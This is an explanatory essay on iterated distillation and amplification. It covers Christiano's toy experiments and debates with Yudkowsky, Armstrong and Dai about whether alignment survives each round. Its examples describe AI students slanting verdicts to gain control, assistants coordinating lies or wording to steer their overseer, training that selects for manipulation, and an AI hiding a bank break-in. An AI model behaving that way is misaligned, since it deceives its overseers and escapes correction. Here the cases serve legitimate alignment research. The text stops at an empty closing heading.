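# Does Alignment Survive Distillation from an Amplified Overseer into a Fast Model?

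## What it means to distill a slow overseer into a fast model

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal from AI alignment research for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or even check. It alternates between two steps. The first, amplification, builds a slow but capable system out of a model, for instance by giving a person many copies of the model to consult. The second, distillation, trains a fast model to produce the same outputs directly. Paul Christiano, who came up with IDA, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. People might have good reason to trust that the slow system is aligned, since a person directs its work. The fast model may not deserve the same trust, and if it doesn't, the proposal fails.

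### Two transit plans and an office full of assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a city official choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Her unaided judgment on something this large may be far off, and if she waited to learn from how such systems turn out, each new data point would take ten years. So she asks one assistant to compare how useful the two designs would be, another to add up the costs, and another to look for things that could go wrong. The assistants split their own questions further. Usefulness becomes questions about particular routes and groups of riders, likely crowding, and how often the trains will be out of service. Cost becomes construction, maintenance, disruption to the streets, and the rate at which to trade money now against money later. The splitting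 continues until each question is small enough for one assistant to settle alone. The assistants then pass their answers back up, and the official combines them.

Now suppose the assistants are copies of one AI model. A *policy* is a model seen as a rule that maps each input to an output or action; here it maps questions to answers. *Decomposition* means splitting a question into easier subquestions whose answers are then combined. *Amplification* means turning a model into a stronger but slower system by calling it many times or by letting it search or think longer. The official and her copies form such a system, which does better than a single copy that must answer immediately. The advantage can be small. Christiano and colleagues require only that working together helps at all, since one copy can still learn from ten that do 10 percent better. When this system supplies answers or ratings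 for training, it is an *amplified overseer*.

*Distillation* means training a model to produce directly what a slower or larger system produces. The office answers many transit questions, a computer records each question with the office's final answer, and training adjusts a model until it gives the same answers without assistants. The office is the *teacher* and the model is the *student*. The trained student is a *fast policy*, which answers in one pass without running the decomposition. One amplification followed by one distillation is a *round*. In the next round, the official gets copies of the improved model as her assistants, so the office gives better answers, which train the next student.

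The official's values enter through the way she combines the answers. She decides how much a reliable night bus is worth against a cheaper tram line, and which risks the city can live with, and nobody writes those decisions down as a formula. The transit office also has no external objective, meaning a measure of success that doesn't depend on the model's or the overseer's opinion. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained on the results of its own slow search, could be judged by who won the game. Christiano and colleagues hope that the student will learn the goal while it learns to be competent.

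The other feature is that the student doesn't inherit the office's procedure. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as something that training discards, and they expect the student to reach its answers in some other way, perhaps by rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as a strength, because cutting an interesting problem into independent pieces is often a wasteful way to solve it. But if we trusted the office because a person could follow its work step by step, that reason doesn't carry over to the student, and we need a different reason to trust the student.

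### Why anyone distills

Running the amplified overseer on every question would avoid distillation, but it would take much more computation. If every question splits into *b* subquestions and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, the bottom of the resulting tree has *b* to the power *d* questions, its leaves. With five subquestions each and six levels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves and 19,531 questions in total. Each additional level multiplies the number of leaves by five. At ten seconds a question, answering all 19,531 one after another would take a little over two days. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The fast model answers in one pass, however deep the tree that produced its training data.

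A city that picks a transit system once in a generation could afford to run the full tree. A service with millions of requests a day could not, and it would probably run the unsafe version if the safe one cost some twenty thousand times as much. Christiano (2017) took this pressure into account in his research goal, which he described in slides from January of that year as producing aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work. He argued that if the aligned versions can't keep up, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment and the unaligned systems gain influence.

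Distillation also makes the scheme repeatable. After one round, the student has absorbed one level of decomposition, so the next overseer can hand it questions that used to need a whole team. Each overseer therefore performs only one level of decomposition (five subquestions and a combination in the example), while the tree that its answers stand for grows one level deeper each round. If all goes well, according to Christiano and colleagues, the final model approximates the behavior of an exponentially large team of copies of the human, without anyone having to assemble that team. But any fault a student picks up also carries over to the next overseer, which uses that student as an assistant.

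### Copying the overseer and earning its approval

The student model can learn by imitating the overseer's answers or from the overseer's ratings of its own answers. In imitation, which Christiano and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments, the student is trained on questions paired with the overseer's answers to give similar answers. In learning from approval, the student proposes its own answers, the overseer rates them, and training reinforces the highly rated ones. Having the overseer rate every answer would be slow, so in practice a second model learns to predict its ratings and supplies them in bulk. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would require learning from approval.

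The two signals fail in different ways. A student that copies tries to write the verdict the office would have written, and its typical problem is that it may not be able to, because the verdict rested on thousands of small findings that the student never makes. A student that learns from approval has more freedom. It may find an argument for the tram that nobody in the office thought of, which might be better or might merely be the kind that impresses the office. Christiano and colleagues give the standard warning for simpler measures, which is that an agent maximizing users' reported satisfaction may manipulate them into reporting it. An amplified overseer is supposed to be harder to fool than a single hurried user. How much harder is an empirical question, and much of what approval training can achieve depends on the answer.

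### What it would mean for alignment to survive

The claim that alignment "survives" distillation can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about the scheme sometimes have different meanings in mind. A few definitions help distinguish them. The *intended behavior* is what the overseer's designers want done on every input, including those absent from training. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs a model is trained on and how often each kind appears. For the transit student, it might be bus and tram plans from mid-sized cities, nearly all of them honest. Inputs that are absent from training or very rare in it, such as a ferry network or a plan whose author inflated the passenger forecasts, are *off-distribution*.

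The weakest claim is that the student gives the same answers as the overseer on questions from the training pool. This is easy to check by holding some of those questions out of training, putting them to both systems and counting the disagreements.

A stronger claim is that the student gives the same answers on new questions too. If asked about a ferry network, the office can split the problem in its usual way and look up what it doesn't know about harbors, but the student has only what it learned from buses and trams. The student also tends to be less accurate than its teacher even on familiar kinds of questions. Christiano and colleagues report that in their experiments the student's accuracy was always below that of the amplified system it imitated. So a scheme that needs perfect agreement on every input would fail.

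Proponents mostly want the student to have no malign failures on any input, even where it is less competent than the overseer. A *benign failure* is an error caused by lack of competence, with no effort directed at a bad outcome. For example, the student might misread a ferry timetable and overstate how many people the boats can carry. A *malign failure* is an error in which the model uses its competence to bring about something its overseer would reject. For example, the student might understand the timetable but slant its verdict so that the city will give it control of the ticketing system.

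This last demand is looser than agreement, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would satisfy it while being useless. But it is also much stricter, since a model that matched the office on 999 questions out of 1,000 might violate it. Over a million requests, that model would differ from the office on 1,000 answers, and the rate of agreement doesn't show what kind of differences those are. If they are muddled cost estimates, the city wastes some money and somebody eventually notices. If the model chose when to differ, a high rate of agreement makes matters worse, because people will have stopped checking.

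A student can get there through *inner misalignment*, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its training signal rewarded, despite scoring well in training. If rail happened to be the better choice in every training question, a student that had come to aim at getting rail built would have a perfect record, and no test on questions from the same pool would reveal the problem. It would still argue skillfully for rail when a bus plan was better.

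Proponents respond with *corrigibility*, a disposition to help the overseer, stay correctable and not undermine oversight. The usual example is the off-switch, where the student stops when the official tells it to. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) adds that a corrigible system helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control of their resources. This is attractive in a student that is bound to be worse than its teacher. A corrigible student may get the ferries wrong, but it will point out that it has never seen a ferry plan before, and it will accept the correction. Christiano grants in the same essay that learned corrigibility can fail in the same ways as anything else a model learns, so it can't protect against those failures by itself.

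In 2018, Christiano asked for objections to his approach in *Prize for probable problems*. One commenter argued that alignment depends strongly on what a system decides in extreme situations, which nobody can easily test, so he saw no reason why even the first step of training would preserve alignment there. The respondent said that the student would fall back on what had been useful in training, but did not claim that it would match its overseer in such situations. Instead, it needed to remain corrigible. That would require corrigibility to be a coherent property that is easy enough to learn, and some technique for preventing catastrophic failures off-distribution. The respondent thought the first condition probable but "far from certain" and was even less confident about the second.

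### Where the proposal came from

Christiano worked out the scheme in a series of blog posts from about 2016. The January 2017 slides present an early form of it as "bootstrapping" reward functions, which means using weaker models to help build the signal that trains a model. Many readers learned of the scheme from a summary by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018) recommended the summary to readers of the forum LessWrong in March 2018. That spring, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He suggested several possible problems himself, including that corrigibility might be incoherent or too hard to learn, or that amplification might not preserve it. Half the money went to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.

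The first experiments came out in October 2018. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's lay account of them, acknowledges that they covered only five toy problems with known solutions, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, and did not yet have a human in the loop.

Companies did not adopt the full scheme to build their models. The models they deploy are trained end-to-end, so one network goes from request to response without a person directing a tree of subquestions. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* says that developers of the strongest models are likely forced to train on whatever mix of data and practice environments gives the best performance. Where developers use decomposition at all, it helps them oversee that training. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, presents amplification this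 way, as a source of better training signals.

Distillation also has a use that the original proposal did not stress. Redwood Research points out that once a strong model exists, its developers can easily generate examples from it, choose which inputs to use, and filter out the examples that show bad behavior before a second model learns from them. The hope is that the student will behave better than its teacher. The older argument continues in 2026 posts that link back to *Corrigibility*, including one addressed in its title to "IDA skeptics" and another called *Against Corrigibility*.

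## One round of amplification and distillation, step by step

The transit office is an illustration. The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018 was much simpler. Its model answered questions about permutations and graphs, and a short program took the official's role. The system is still useful for learning the mechanics, because a reader can follow every step by hand and check every answer.

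### The parts and how they run together

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H, the model in training X, and the amplified overseer Amplify^H(X), which is H with several copies of X to consult. Given a question, H chooses a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. H then chooses the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these exchanges gives a final answer. Because H asks the subquestions one at a time, later ones can build on earlier answers.

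X needs millions of examples, more than any person could work through. So a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give after seeing the subanswers. H′ never has to solve a whole problem, so it should need much less data than X. Once it predicts H well, it can produce X's training data in H's place.

Four processes run in parallel:

- H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records a transcript of each one, with every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer.
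- H′ trains on these transcripts to make the decisions that H made.
- H′ takes H's place, answers newly sampled questions with X's help, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
- X trains on the stored pairs. It sees a question and an answer, and none of the subquestions in between.

They have to run together because X keeps changing. Early on, X's subanswers are nonsense, and H has to work with them anyway. Later they are mostly right, and an H′ trained only on early transcripts would not have learned to use them, so H′ keeps learning until the end. As a result, the experiment has no clean boundary between rounds, and X is both the student and the assistant. To keep this loop stable, the assistants run on an average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 training batches, instead of the latest one.

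*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares the scheme to a recursive algorithm. The model first learns to answer the easiest problems (the base case) and to reduce a problem to slightly easier ones (the recursive step). It then moves up one level of difficulty per round.

### Thirteen steps along a permutation

A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 sends each number to one of those numbers, and no two to the same one. Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 7, 7 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The power σᵏ(x) is the number you get by starting at x and applying σ *k* times. What is σ¹³(1)?

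H's rule is to halve the power. For an even power, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and for an odd power H applies σ once more at the end. Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H asks X for σ⁶(1). If X is good enough, it returns 7. H then asks X for σ⁶(7) and gets 5. Finally, H looks up σ(5), which is 8, and answers 8.

Christiano and colleagues call the last lookup a primitive question. When H asks one, it gets the correct answer immediately, without using X. Primitive questions are the overseer's only direct access to the permutation. H never sees the full list of arrows, which would matter if the input were a hundred-page design document that no human could take in at once.

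At the start of training, X answers at random, so H's answer to the question about σ¹³ is useless. But H can do squares and cubes without help. For σ³(1), it looks up three arrows in a row and gets 3, 6 and then 2. Correct answers for the powers 2 and 3 enter the training data right away, and X learns them. Once X can answer cubes, H can compute σ⁶(1) as σ³(σ³(1)). X gives 2 for the inner question and 7 for the outer one. X then learns the powers from 4 to 7, which lets H handle 8 to 15, including our 13. Two more doublings take X to 63, the largest power in the experiment.

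Halving doesn't save work by itself. If H split σ¹³(1) all the way down to single arrows, it would need 13 lookups, the same as following the arrows one at a time, because each half has a different starting point and H has to work out both. The saving comes from distillation. When X can already compute sixth powers, H needs two calls and one lookup, and after X has learned from H's answer, one call to X is enough. Christiano and colleagues note that none of their decompositions would be efficient if run directly as a recursive algorithm.

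### Five toy tasks

Permutation powering was one of five tasks. In each, X received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them, and a hand-coded algorithm played the role of H.

| Task | Question for X | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k steps? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable whose definition refers to other variables? | 6,000 |
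| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t in a directed graph? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The shortest-path task is instructive because H barely breaks the problem down. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbor of x. It checks that both candidates are neighbors of x and keeps the one X estimates is closer to y. While X is useless, H ends up with a random neighbor. Once X is slightly better than chance, choosing between two candidates gives slightly better answers than X alone, and X trains on the result. When X's answers don't fit together, for instance when X proposes a first step that isn't next to x, H can return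 a question mark instead of a distance.

Each task started with instances of size 8 and grew to size 64, increasing whenever X could reproduce at least 85 percent of the answers in its data set. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the correct answers, with the same gradual increase in size. Amplification reached similar accuracy and was at worst modestly slower. They had hoped for no more than this, since amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers to train on.

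The standard model needed tens of millions of labeled examples, against the 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H in the table. The difference is only in outside help, since X still trained on a huge number of examples that the system generated for itself. It needed so little help because the rules for splitting these problems are so simple. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more help, perhaps with a good language model in the role of H′.

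Generating the answers by amplification roughly doubled the computation per question. The amplified system calls X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each to answer a question, and X then trains on the resulting question-answer pair about 10 times before the system discards it. Producing an answer therefore takes about as much computation as learning from it. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, which kept the total training time the same.

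### Why X stays behind its overseer

In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues tracked the accuracy of X and of the amplified system separately for each range of powers. They say X constantly lags behind the amplified system because it is learning to imitate a system that improves as X does.

They also found that the amplified system is slightly less accurate on one range of powers than X is on the range below, because H needs several correct subanswers to get one answer right. Suppose X gets sixth powers right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent. Then H gets two correct sixth powers in a row only about 94 percent of the time, and X has to learn thirteenth powers from the resulting answers. Whether such losses add up over many rounds is a separate question, but in these experiments they stayed small enough for X to learn the highest powers.

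I would not treat the gap as a law, though a reader might be tempted to.

A student can in principle be more accurate than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random, because the mistakes tend to cancel out in training and the student learns the consistent pattern in the correct answers.

### Throwing the decomposition away

The trained X reads all the arrows at once, passes them through six neural network layers, and uses three more layers to answer the question. Nothing in this process resembles the transcript above.

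A student could also use another procedure for our permutation. The arrows form a single loop of eight numbers, so every eight steps lead back to the start. Dividing 13 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, so 13 steps from 1 end where five steps do, at 8. A student that worked this way would agree with H every time without computing a sixth power. The experiments measured accuracy, which would be the same for this student and one that does compute it.

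Evans and colleagues point out that the student often has to find another way to answer, because a single call to a model generally can't do the work of an exponentially large tree of subquestions. For example, a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct answers, so training it on its own answers won't help. They expect distillation to be imperfect in general, and suggest using the slow system whenever the fast one isn't good enough.

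The student's freedom may also reduce its accuracy outside the training distribution. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning from the same worked solutions. To solve add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, the recursive model opens a fresh context for each part. It sees only "square 4" while it works on the square, and passes back only the answer, 6. The other model reads the whole solution as one long text. On problems like those in training, the other model needed more examples to match the recursive model. On solutions only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

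This happens because the long text contains clues unrelated to the rule. If an inner result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, copying it is simpler than computing, and training favors the simpler method. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can be perfect on complete solutions from the training distribution and still fail when asked to solve one part alone.

This doesn't carry over directly to X, which writes out no steps. The 2018 design also has some protection against that particular failure, because X has to answer the subquestions as separate questions during training. But the general worry still applies. H sees only small pieces of the problem, while X learns from H's answers without that restriction and can use any rule that produces those answers on the training questions.

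### What the experiment could not test

The 2018 experiments tested roughly the weakest claim about alignment surviving distillation, that the student matches the overseer on questions like those it was trained on. The test questions were new but came from the same five families and the same range of sizes as the training questions.

Christiano and colleagues also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask would come up reasonably often. In permutation powering, they gave equal weight to each of the power ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. If they had drawn powers uniformly from 2 to 63, only about 3 percent of the questions would have been squares or cubes, which all the higher powers depend on. They could choose the questions this way easily because they knew in advance what H would ask. Nobody knows in advance every subquestion a transit official will ask,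 and Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to find a distribution that covers them.

They list other simplifications. The program in H's place always split the problem correctly, so the results don't show whether people can split real problems usefully, or whether H′ could learn the messy way people would do it. The tasks had answers that a computer could check, so accuracy could be measured, but the method is intended for tasks without such answers. X learned only by copying, not from the overseer's ratings. Evans and colleagues add that a new model was trained for each task, so no model had to choose among kinds of decomposition.

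The experiment shows that training can be stable without correct answers to learn from, which was in doubt beforehand. It also provides very little evidence about malign failures, or what a capable student would end up wanting. X's answer was a number, a label or a vertex, and H's program contained no value judgments that X could have failed to learn, so a wrong answer was only a mistake.

### Later versions with language models

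In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other implementation and no published work that applied the method to natural language. Several later projects use the same loop, making better answers slowly and then training on them, but they amplify in different ways.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, dropped decomposition. Their small models answered problems slightly harder than those they had trained on, then trained on their own answers. A model that started with additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, reached 100 digits. In multiplication, a model that started with numbers of up to five digits got only 13.7 percent of six-by-six-digit problems right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then had five separately trained models answer each problem, discarded suspiciously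 short answers, and kept only those that at least four models shared for the next round. This made accuracy nearly perfect up to nine-by-nine digits. The vote is a kind of amplification, since five models are slower and more reliable than one. Lee and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zhang and Parkes (2023) that is closer to the 2018 scheme. In each round, a model solved additions by writing out its steps and then learned to give the answers without them.

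In *LADDER* (2025), a language model writes simpler variants of integrals it can't solve and practices on those. Its score on undergraduate integration problems rose from 1 to 82 percent. However, the model doesn't combine the variants' solutions into an answer to the original problem. The method also relies on a formal verifier, a program that checks whether a solution is correct. The 2018 method was designed to work without this kind of external objective.

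*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. The model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 21 percent to 66 percent after 30 training steps, and was 65 percent after 50. Meanwhile, its average answer grew from about 3,500 tokens (word fragments) to about 20,000. The model became much more accurate but also slower, whereas distillation in Christiano's scheme is meant to produce a fast model.

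The company Deep Cogito uses the name IDA for its own training method. According to its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), which introduced models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, amplification lets the model use more computation, for example by reasoning at length, checking its answers or sampling several answers. Distillation then trains the model to reach the improved result more directly. No person decides how to split a question or weigh the parts. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to 671 billion parameters, and the company reports that its largest model matched a leading open reasoning model from DeepSeek with reasoning chains 60 percent shorter. Deep Cogito calls IDA an alignment strategy and says it uses the method in every domain, including those where answers can't be verified. But both announcements report only capability benchmarks and don't compare the distilled model's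 behavior with that of the slower system it learned from.

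## The argument that every round preserves alignment

Since none of these projects measured alignment, the case that IDA keeps a system aligned rests mainly on an argument. It takes the form of mathematical induction, which establishes a claim about an endless series of cases by proving the first case and then proving that each case leads to the next. Write Aₙ for the model after *n* rounds and H, as before, for the human. The argument then runs:

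1. The starting premise: H and the first model, A₀, are aligned.
2. The amplification premise: if Aₙ is aligned, then H working with many copies of Aₙ forms an aligned system.
3. The distillation premise: if that system is aligned, then so is Aₙ₊₁, the fast model that learns from it.
4. The conclusion: every later model is aligned, after any number of rounds.

The argument has a valid form. If A₀ is aligned, then so is H working with copies of A₀, and so is A₁, and so is H working with copies of A₁. A critic has to reject a premise or show that "aligned" changes meaning between steps.

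In a 2018 critique published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly attacks the amplification premise. He also doubts that anyone could carry out the distillation safely. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raises no real objection to distillation in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), but argues that "aligned" means something different at each level of power. Wei Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), worries that cutting questions into small pieces destroys the human judgment that amplification should pass on.

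Armstrong also lists the assumption that some human experts can keep applying amplification until the system reaches any desired level of capability. The proposal depends on this assumption, but the conclusion about alignment doesn't, since a model that never did anything would pass every round.

### What Christiano claims about aligned parts

In the discussion under Dai's essay, Christiano wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." For example, suppose the official in the transit office asks for the wording most likely to get a plan through the city council. One assistant proposes fifty wordings, another estimates how the council would react to each, and a third picks the one most likely to succeed. Each assistant answers honestly, but the wording they produce together is manipulative.

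In his replies to Yudkowsky, which MIRI published alongside the critique, Christiano makes the narrower claim that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. Optimization searches through many options and keeps whichever scores best on some measure, so it also keeps unintended tricks that raise the score. Christiano therefore wants to start with weak agents that don't run harmful searches, combine them in a way that adds capability without starting one, and then repeat.

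So the amplification premise depends on which questions H asks. In Christiano's example of a user who wants toast, if H asks for the fastest way to make it, the assistant searches for speed alone. H should instead ask for a method along with its advantages and drawbacks. Similarly, H should ask "what should I do, given my best guess about the user's values?" rather than which behavior is best according to that guess. Someone acting on a guess still has a reason to check with the user, whereas the behavior that scores best on the guess may not include checking.

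One entrant to *Prize for probable problems*, who posted as eric_langlois, thought this would be hard to sustain. The tempting way to use an office of assistants is to ask what each action would lead to and how good that outcome would be. This is a search over actions, and it goes wrong wherever H misjudges an outcome. The entrant doubted that writing rules for H to prevent such errors would be any easier than writing them for another kind of AI.

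A proof by induction often has to establish a stronger claim than the one people care about. Suppose you want to prove that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a perfect square (1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Knowing only that the sum so far is a square doesn't help, because a square plus an odd number may not be one (16 + 3 = 19). But if you claim that the sum is exactly *n*², then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². A property that carries over at every step is an *inductive invariant*. When Dai asked whether amplification would preserve alignment only in combination with something else, Christiano replied that one could either strengthen the invariant or change how amplification works. His candidate for the stronger property is corrigibility.

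### Good people carrying out a computation

Yudkowsky starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and produces sensible answers in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese, since the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. He applies the same reasoning to values, so if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man's own taste in food has no influence on the order.

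Thousands of kind and honest people could take the man's place, each carrying out one step of a computer program by reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol. If the program designs a weapon, their kindness makes no difference. Yudkowsky adds that letting them break the rules whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because none of them can tell what the symbols are for. In his view, an agent's alignment applies only to what the agent understands.

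Christiano described to Yudkowsky a version of a large amplified system in which people work for a single day and route messages to each other, and nobody has the whole picture. They work for only a day because nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month. Yudkowsky asks how such workers, who arrive knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks. He chose this example because no everyday comparison conveys the idea well enough to build anything with it. He argues that the workers would either never invent it or do so by operating a program they don't understand, in which case their good intentions wouldn't carry over to the result. He would worry less about a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos.

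Christiano agrees that aligned workers can carry out unaligned optimization, and that the scheme would then still face the problem it was meant to solve. But he thinks people can divide difficult intellectual work into pieces without anyone having to run an opaque program, and he describes the dispute as being about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He proposed trying simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The toy tasks of 2018 can't settle the dispute because their decompositions were written by hand. A useful test would need a problem that nobody involved already knows how to divide.

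The entrant eric_langlois gave the objection a more technical form, which earned $3,000 of Christiano's prize. Many pieces of software turn out to be able to run any program if given the right input, and an office that answers general questions would probably have the same property. An attacker could then submit a question that is really a program, and the workers would execute it one harmless-looking step at a time. Showing each worker only a small part of the question protects that worker from manipulation, but it also makes the attack harder for the office to notice.

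A model that imitated a person perfectly would have that person's values, which Yudkowsky considers the most interesting idea in the proposal. But he objects that such a model would need every human ability in addition to its own, so it would be a superintelligence that nobody had aligned yet. Anyone who could get it to imitate faithfully could presumably have aligned it directly. A weaker learner would be enough for a less exact imitation, but Yudkowsky fears that the guarantee of shared values would then quickly disappear.

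Christiano argues that people can build aligned AI in small steps. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky in 2017, he pointed out that people can produce an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they try to produce one with an IQ of 200. Training changes a model gradually, so its intelligence grows almost continuously, and the smartest aligned system available is always close behind the one in training. The aim is to maintain alignment as an inductive invariant from the beginning, when the models are still weaker than people, instead of adding it abruptly to an extremely powerful one. This works well if a small increase in intelligence brings only a small change in what a model might do wrong, which Armstrong gives reasons to doubt.

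### Aligned for which tasks, and with which powers

Most systems are aligned only within limits. A spam filter serves its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong also mentions a box-moving agent that is aligned as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. Looking one move further would hardly make the agent more intelligent, but it might no longer do what its designers wanted.

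He writes T[n] for the tasks that Aₙ will attempt and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose among, as a rough measure of its power. One thing that "preserving alignment" could mean is:

- If Aₙ is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned on T[n] using P[n].

Armstrong agrees that some process could probably guarantee this. But the new model takes on bigger tasks and has more options, so the induction needs a different statement:

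- If Aₙ is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1].

In the transit office, A₃ might only be able to estimate and report passenger numbers, while A₄ might negotiate with construction firms and sign the contracts. Years of honest passenger estimates are little evidence of how a model behaves once it can commit the city's money.

Giving each assistant a small and apparently harmless job doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Armstrong imagines an assistant that must drive someone to an important meeting and finds a pigeon in the road. The assistant may run the bird over if it is one of a city's thousands of pigeons, but not if it is the last male of its species. To decide correctly, the assistant needs either the whole context or a list of every tradeoff it might face. Decomposition was meant to let assistants work without the whole context, and a complete list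 would be about as hard to write as a full account of human values.

H's presence in every round is a weaker safeguard than it looks. At high levels, H can't read the underlying material and relies on assistants to summarize it and to predict what each policy would do. Armstrong argues that the assistants' choice of wording can push H toward any decision. H has no recourse if the assistants coordinate their lies. A bias shared by all the copies has the same effect without coordination, and even strictly true statements can mislead H. People's preferences are also partly unsettled and contradictory, so a summary may shape what H wants as well as what H believes. For example, the official could sincerely endorse a tram line that her assistants had in effect chosen for her.

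Armstrong also describes how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks many copies for a plan, gives each a different random starting point, and stops when one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then yields a model that is good at quickly producing plans H will accept. After a few more rounds, the model may have become extremely good at manipulating H. Any imperfect test for alignment creates the same pressure, because only models that look good on the test continue. Christiano wants to keep out this kind of optimization. Armstrong thinks this particular case would be easy to patch, but that patching until nobody can find another hole is a disastrous way to make a system safe.

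Christiano later confirmed to Armstrong that he means something stronger by "aligned." An aligned agent won't take unaligned actions, and it will also judge a more capable agent's decisions in a way that preserves this same property. Armstrong accepted that this property carries over from round to round, but he found it much less intuitive because H must now vouch for A₀'s judgment of its successors as well as its good behavior. He suspected that any such property would either be too narrow to make a powerful system safe or already contain a full description of human values, in which case the induction would add nothing.

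### Corrigibility as the invariant

Dai replied to Armstrong's critique that it had left out the central idea, which is that the models in Christiano's scheme need to learn corrigibility from H but don't need to acquire H's values. The change from T[n] to T[n+1] is then less threatening, because a model that doesn't know what to do about the pigeon can ask. Dai presented this as Christiano's hope, and warned that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values. Learning corrigibility from H also requires H to be corrigible, and a religious fanatic in that role might not be.

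Christiano's *Corrigibility* explains why a corrigible disposition might carry over where values wouldn't. If an agent cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals, a slight difference in those goals turns the two into adversaries. A corrigible agent instead switches itself off because the overseer currently wants it to. When it helps build a successor, it tries to give the successor the overseer's preferences rather than its own imperfect copy of them. Christiano argues that an amplified system would correct gradual drift in its values in the same way, as long as the drift wasn't large enough to destroy corrigibility. If errors do shrink like this over many rounds, which is a separate question, it makes sense to treat alignment as a property that a model either has or lacks, as the premises require.

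Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, doubted that the concept is definite enough. In his example, a valet helps an aging billionaire divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could manipulate him by putting flattering photographs of one grandnephew on top of the pile, while a corrigible valet would pick a fair selection. But suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows he also likes flattery. Suppose he is going senile and wants the decision he would have made in his prime. Then it is unclear which version of the billionaire the valet should keep in control.

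Christiano replied that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can object and it will stop. If it doesn't admit this, further questions will tend to expose inconsistencies unless it builds an elaborate web of lies, which would be a flagrant failure rather than a borderline one. Armstrong answered that a billionaire's manipulative valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Dai pointed to an AI that is completely honest but has a skewed understanding of moral philosophy, and presents its arguments so clearly that they are very persuasive. The user could ask it many questions, find nothing wrong, and end up believing something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He said the AI should be corrigible to the user as the user currently is, and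 that the quality of its moral reasoning needs separate work.

Dai's own essay raises a problem with amplification itself. Translators can't access most of their knowledge of a language through introspection, and they draw on it when they see a whole sentence but not when they see isolated fragments. The same may be true of a person's sense of what it means to help someone. If H sees only small pieces of each task, to protect against manipulation, the system might learn from an overseer that takes everything literally. Dai imagines an AI that, told to make some money, hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano classed that as a lack of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it expected the user to correct it, and he hopes that a system can avoid incorrigibility even while its understanding is poor. He called the essay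 a reasonable but not decisive objection.

### Models that help to train their successors

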